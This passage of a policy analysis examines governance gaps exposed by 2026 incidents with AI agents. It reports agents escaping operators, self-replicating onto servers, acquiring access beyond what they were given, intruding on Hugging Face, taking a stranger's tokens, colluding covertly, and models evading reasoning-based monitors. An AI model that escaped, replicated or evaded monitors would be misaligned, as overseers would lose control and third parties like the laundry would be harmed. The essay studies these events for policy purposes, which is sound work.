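*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is the fullest plan for responding once an AI is out of control. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible".

If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is of no use, and Gruetzemacher recommends making such a situation less likely in advance, for example with physical switches that let people shut down energy infrastructure. If it is merely very costly, the right response depends on whether the AI is working against people or the loss of control is accidental, as when many automated systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene. There are three classes of severity:

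| Class | An AI working against people | An accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing power, with a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Switching off power and production, even at a catastrophic cost | Shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

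The measures for accidents resemble the automatic halts on stock exchanges, which trip quickly and reset easily. Against an opponent that adapts, someone has to authorise deliberate escalation and keep it in place until checks show that the threat has gone. Both responses have two stages. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone relaxes the containment, because the same thing could otherwise happen again.

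That last point applies to the supplier. If it repairs its server on Monday and restarts the same agent with the same permissions, the agent may copy itself again at the next crash. The distinction between accidents and opponents is less helpful here, and nobody at hour 20 could tell which kind of agent they had anyway. The copies have no harmful goal, but they replace any server they lose, so an automatic halt that soon resets would not contain them.

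The framework also leaves out detection, verification and the politics between countries, which cause most of the problems in Vienna. Gruetzemacher argues that the response should still work even if detection and verification work badly. That is plausible for the most drastic measures, since a government can cut off a whole network without knowing which machine the AI is on. It is wrong for smaller measures, because nobody can isolate a server they have not found. Poor detection therefore pushes governments towards either doing nothing or taking measures that hurt many bystanders. A 2025 analysis from the RAND research institute, which Gruetzemacher cites, examines the most drastic measures, including shutting down the internet and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere.

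Gruetzemacher wrote the framework for catastrophes, and an escape involving four servers is far too small to count as one. The October practices deal with agents inside a company's own systems, so they don't cover an agent that has escaped its operator. Small escapes like this one may be the most common kind, but neither set of guidance addresses them.

### What NIST's workshop found, and the complaint about victims

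Internal Report 8621, on the May workshop, covers current practice in handling AI incidents, existing resources, and gaps in preparedness and response. NIST plans to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, all of whom help build, deploy or use the agent. The laundry, the teacher and the hosting companies belong to none of these groups.

The workshop papers also focus on agents that still have an operator. One abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), from Amazon Web Services, argues that companies need to rethink every phase of incident response when the asset under attack is an autonomous agent, but the agent in question still has an owner. Raunak and Cihon's examples of malfunction include invented facts, flattery that encourages delusions and failures in critical infrastructure, but none involves an agent that has escaped its operator's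 control.

The laundry can at least use NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the workshop that the guide is for incident response teams in every organisation. For the laundry, a break-in is a cybersecurity incident whoever caused it. The guide can help the laundry restore its deleted orders and fix the vulnerability, but it cannot identify who deleted the orders.

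Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is slightly unfair to the October practices, since one of the ten is about affected parties and another recommends a channel for hearing from them. But the complaint is right that companies make the decisions. None of the practices lets a victim demand the agent's logs, a copy of the investigation or even a reply. If a company decides that an incident was too minor to mention, the victim may never learn about it.

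### Who pays for the damage

An AI agent cannot own money or appear in court, so it cannot take the blame in anyone else's place. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by the security adviser Anna Collard, argues that accountability returns to the organisations that decided what the agent could access and what would restrain it. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission also says that responsibility stays with people and companies.

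Criminal law fits poorly because computer crimes such as unauthorised access usually require intention or knowledge, and neither the hotel nor the supplier knew what the copies were doing. Collard therefore expects attention to turn to whether the organisation understood what the agent could do, could have foreseen it exceeding its authority, and took reasonable steps. A "misconfiguration" may then be evidence of carelessness instead of an excuse. After the break-ins of summer 2026, a supplier that let its agent download and install anything would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

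The hotel has a better defence because it bought a finished product and gave it an ordinary job. The model's developer does too, because it had no contact with the supplier and no control over how it used the weights. The supplier is therefore the most likely to pay, if the laundry can identify it.

Even then, the laundry might recover little. Austrian courts, like those in many European countries, are reluctant to make one business compensate another for purely financial losses when the two have no contract, although a court might treat deleted data as damaged property. New EU rules on defective products explicitly cover software, but they would not help a laundry company because they allow claims only by individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes. They also apply only to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026.

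The teacher will probably get a refund within weeks, because card companies have rules for unauthorised charges and do not need to find the thief first. If the laundry has cyber cover, its insurer could similarly pay. EU countries solved a comparable problem on the roads by requiring a national body to compensate people injured by unidentified drivers. A similar fund for victims of unidentified agents would need contributions, presumably from the companies that sell agents, and a way to exclude claims for ordinary hacks. Neither the AI Act nor the new US state laws create such a fund.

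Courts can use existing law to decide who is to blame, because that decision can wait. A court can spend two years reading logs and hearing experts, and its judgment will still be just as useful to the laundry. The threat of such a judgment may also make suppliers more careful before they release an agent, which is a good reason to keep the rule that companies are responsible. Once an agent has escaped, however, the same threat may discourage its supplier from admitting that the agent was theirs. A court in Vienna can also order the supplier to pay, but it would achieve nothing by ordering the supplier to switch off a server in Singapore that the supplier cannot reach.

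## Why these cases stayed uncovered

The laundry in Vienna had to report its own data breach by a legal deadline, but nobody was required to look for the agent that caused it. Gaps like this may exist because the people who wrote the rules regulated the wrong thing, relied on old assumptions about attackers, lacked a test, considered the scenarios unlikely, or ran out of time and political support. Each of these explanations accounts for only some of the uncovered cases.

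### Rules for one model or one company

Under most rules for advanced AI, a developer tests what a model can do, usually before release, and chooses safeguards to match. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this model-level governance. This approach was reasonable at first because only a few companies train leading models, and a model's abilities used to depend mostly on the computing power and data used to train it.

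An agent's abilities increasingly depend on what happens after training. Goemans and colleagues cite a small Qwen model that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini once it could use more computing power on each problem. Better scaffolding can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent built on a language model to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Large numbers of interacting agents may also have effects that no test of a single model could predict.

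With the hotel's agent, for example, the developer tested the model before the supplier gave it a payment card, passwords and a year of memory, and before the laundries had agents of their own.

Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if regulators paid more attention to deployers and cloud companies. But they want to keep model-level rules and add to them. The pricing experiments support their proposal, since the same agent could keep prices high with one opponent and compete with another.

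Ruan makes a similar argument about organisations. In April 2026 Ruan judged four frameworks (NIST's AI risk framework, the EU AI Act, the Berkeley profile and Singapore's framework) broadly adequate for agents that one organisation designs and runs, but insufficient for agents that meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The main example is OpenClaw, software for agents that people run independently and that can get new skills from a public registry. One attack planted 1,184 malicious skills in that registry.

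Ruan also formally compared five frameworks, using NIST's planned agent standards in place of its risk framework and adding the Council of Europe's AI convention. Ruan concluded that even a community of agents that followed all five would have no way to coordinate them. The comparison uses a checklist from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and one of the institutions Ruan lists as missing is "kinship and socialization", which a purchasing agent probably doesn't need. Even without the checklist, there is a simpler problem, which is that each framework mostly covers how an organisation should manage its own agents. All three companies in the delivery-van case could have followed that advice and still ended up with higher prices.

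This explanation fits the office-supplies case less well, because the agent had one operator and one payment card. A rule for a single organisation could easily have covered the $32,400 it spent.

### Rules for human attackers and obedient software

Security specialists have traditionally worried about people breaking in and expected software to do what its owner set it up to do. Many rules still reflect this. Anthropic's main security standard excluded sophisticated insiders, banks identify customers by their passports, and computer-crime law usually depends on intent or knowledge. These rules may not cover an agent that exceeds its authority, because it may have valid credentials, no passport and no criminal intent.

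OpenAI had partly abandoned these assumptions before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its 2025 framework distinguished safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model that causes harm by itself. One argument OpenAI suggested for the safety of such a model was that it might lack the permissions or output channels to do damage, but the shared software store turned out to be such a channel.

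According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also monitored some of its own models. It concentrated on internal use of its leading models and on its frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest because they could combine strong abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. It did not monitor every run that used tools. The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion started with very little access and acquired the rest, so ranking them by the access they were supposed to have was a poor way to judge the danger.

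Dropping the old assumptions still leaves some gaps. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA planned for an agent that would not cooperate, but not for one that nobody controlled.

### No accepted test

A regulator that sets a capability threshold needs a way to tell when a model has crossed it. Without an accepted test, a court would struggle to penalise a company that disputed the regulator's finding.

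OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older technology, and either immediate or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria exclude many risks, partly because nobody has a standard way to measure whether an agent could support itself for a year, or whether agents from ten companies would collude.

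But a company can act without a definite measurement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. From then on, it required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools. Its governance framework describes treating other models the same way when OpenAI could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold. A regulator could do the same, although it would sometimes restrict a harmless model.

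Some gaps have little to do with capabilities, so the lack of a test does not explain them either. A hotel can cap its agent's monthly spending, or have someone review each payment within a day, without knowing how capable the agent is.

### Did the drafters think the scenarios were remote?

OpenAI's treatment of replication is a useful test of this explanation, because the company has published its reasoning at several stages.

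OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included replication in its tracked category "model autonomy". A model rated Medium if it could complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server or finishing a paid freelance job. It rated Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, or get its own weights past existing security. OpenAI would not develop a model further if it still rated Critical after safeguards.

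In April 2025 OpenAI split this category. It continued to track AI self-improvement but reclassified long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as research categories. OpenAI said its threat models for these two (its accounts of how the abilities would lead to severe harm) were "not yet sufficiently mature". It promised to develop the threat models, improve the tests and publish summaries where feasible.

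| Date | Status of replication | Consequence if a model can do it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Critical level of a tracked category | No further development unless safeguards lower the rating |
| April 2025 | Research category | OpenAI may start tracking it |
| November 2026 | Still not a tracked category | No threshold of its own |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the same three tracked categories as the 2025 framework. OpenAI had announced in August that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework, but three months later replication was still not a tracked category.

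In 2023, OpenAI used thresholds that it called speculative, but in 2025 it wanted a mature threat model before tracking a risk. This higher standard supports the measurement explanation better than the idea that OpenAI thought replication was unlikely.

The change also left some kinds of replication covered by other categories. OpenAI's 2025 definition excludes replication that relies on abilities it tracks elsewhere, which avoids counting the same ability twice. An agent that copies itself by hacking, as in Palisade's tests, therefore comes mainly under cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it applied its strongest safeguards yet to them. Only agents that spread by other means, such as renting servers with money they have earned or stolen, remain in the research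 category. The agent in Vienna spread this way.

An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was positive about the research categories but raised the concern that models might undermine safeguards in ways that were hard to notice. OpenAI had also placed that ability in a research category, and its definition of the ability included a model colluding with the models that oversee it.

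There is better evidence that OpenAI misjudged what its models could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave this as the reason nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Soon after the intrusion became public, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that experts were concerned the models might already have crossed one of the company's red lines. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but even a clear rule has no effect while the company underestimates the model.

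Misjudgement does much less to explain why everyday risks stayed uncovered. Anyone with office experience could have predicted that staff would use their own agents and that logs would go unread. The EU Code also treats self-exfiltration and collusion as serious enough to name, though it leaves most of the detail to the companies.

### Slow drafting and the fight over US law

Agents have been changing faster than institutions can write rules about them, and NIST's unfinished agent standards are one result. Voluntary guidance is quicker to produce, but an agency that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to ask little of them. Some official work is also secret. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI but decided not to publish it. As a result, deployers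 cannot learn from it, and outsiders cannot tell whether it covers any of the four risks.

Hiscott and colleagues also report that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face intrusion. By the autumn, people were arguing about what a federal law should contain. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

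In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control.

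The charge has some basis. A large lab can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and the leaked bill shows that a company can ask for regulation while trying to limit it. But a waiting period sets back the company with the strongest model the most, and the government could use its power to block Anthropic's own training. Congress could also reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting small ones, as California does by requiring frameworks only from companies above a revenue threshold.

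Even if Congress adopted everything Amodei proposed, most of these cases would stay uncovered. The proposals apply to leading labs, so the supplier in Vienna, the lamp shops and the company with the office-supplies agent would have the same duties as before.

Politics also does little to explain the gaps in advice that needed no legislation. Singapore and the six cyber agencies published such advice for deployers, and neither called for a limit on total spending. The October practices came out less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so agencies can work quickly when the problem is clear.

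### The case for waiting

Some of these gaps may result from good judgement. Legislators who write rules before they understand a technology can easily require the wrong control, and a law is harder to correct than a company policy.

In August 2026, for example, reading a model's written reasoning looked like one of the most promising ways to catch a misbehaving agent, and OpenAI built much of its new monitoring around it. OpenAI estimated that the whole system would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored, so a company spending $10 million on that work would spend about $2 million more. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. By November, as Mowshowitz describes,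 GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. If a legislature had made such monitoring compulsory in August, it would have committed companies to an expensive control just as that control was becoming less reliable.

The developers may also reduce the problem without new laws. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, though a model might also receive fewer flags because it is better at evading monitors.

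Companies can quickly revise their own rules when those rules turn out to be wrong. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2023 and removed it from its framework sixteen months later. Because OpenAI signed the EU Code, it must still consider harmful manipulation, which overlaps with persuasion. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. Supporters of waiting to make rules could reasonably say that the Code locked in the wrong method too early. Their opponents could reply that it has stopped a company from dropping a risk that the company finds inconvenient to test. The legal thresholds for training compute are a clearer example of early rules becoming outdated, since smaller models can now match larger ones by working longer on each problem.

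Existing law may also be enough for most agents, most of the time. General law already has many rules about who pays when something goes wrong, and most agents do work in which mistakes cost little to fix. If the hotel's agent orders laundry twice, the hotel can complain to its supplier and change the agent's settings. Imposing special duties on every business with a booking agent could easily cost more than the duplicate orders those duties would prevent.

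The incidents of 2026 weaken the argument that early rules could lock in the wrong controls. Many of OpenAI's repairs were ordinary security measures, such as isolating networks, removing vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges. Security specialists had recommended these for years, so a rule that required them in 2025 would probably have aged well. The argument applies much more to new techniques, such as reading a model's reasoning.

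The incidents also show that evidence emerges slowly when nobody is required to look for it or report it. OpenAI took 91 days to discover that an agent had taken tokens from a stranger's wallet, and Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August. Both companies chose to publish their findings, but another company might have kept quiet. People who want to wait for better evidence therefore have good reason to support mandatory incident reporting, even if they oppose every other new rule. In its own policy proposals, OpenAI similarly favours agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as governments learn from experience.

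The incidents do not show that earlier regulation would have prevented the harm. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI in the spring to monitor its riskiest work, the regulator would probably have accepted the company's own ranking of that work, which left out the runs that escaped. On 27 June, staff received a correct alert and let the test continue, so a rule requiring alerts would not have helped either. The worst cases came from tests with safeguards switched off, and nobody has reported a death or damage on a catastrophic scale. The incidents provide almost no evidence about pricing agents or agents that pay their own running costs.

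Waiting is therefore more sensible for some gaps than for others. A ban on pricing agents that retaliate could punish ordinary competition, and a threshold for self-supporting agents would need a test that does not exist. A duty to keep an agent's logs and report its escape has drawbacks too, especially for privacy, but it does not require predicting what agents will be able to do next year. Without this duty, investigators may later need logs that nobody kept, and a legislature can repeal the duty if it proves useless.
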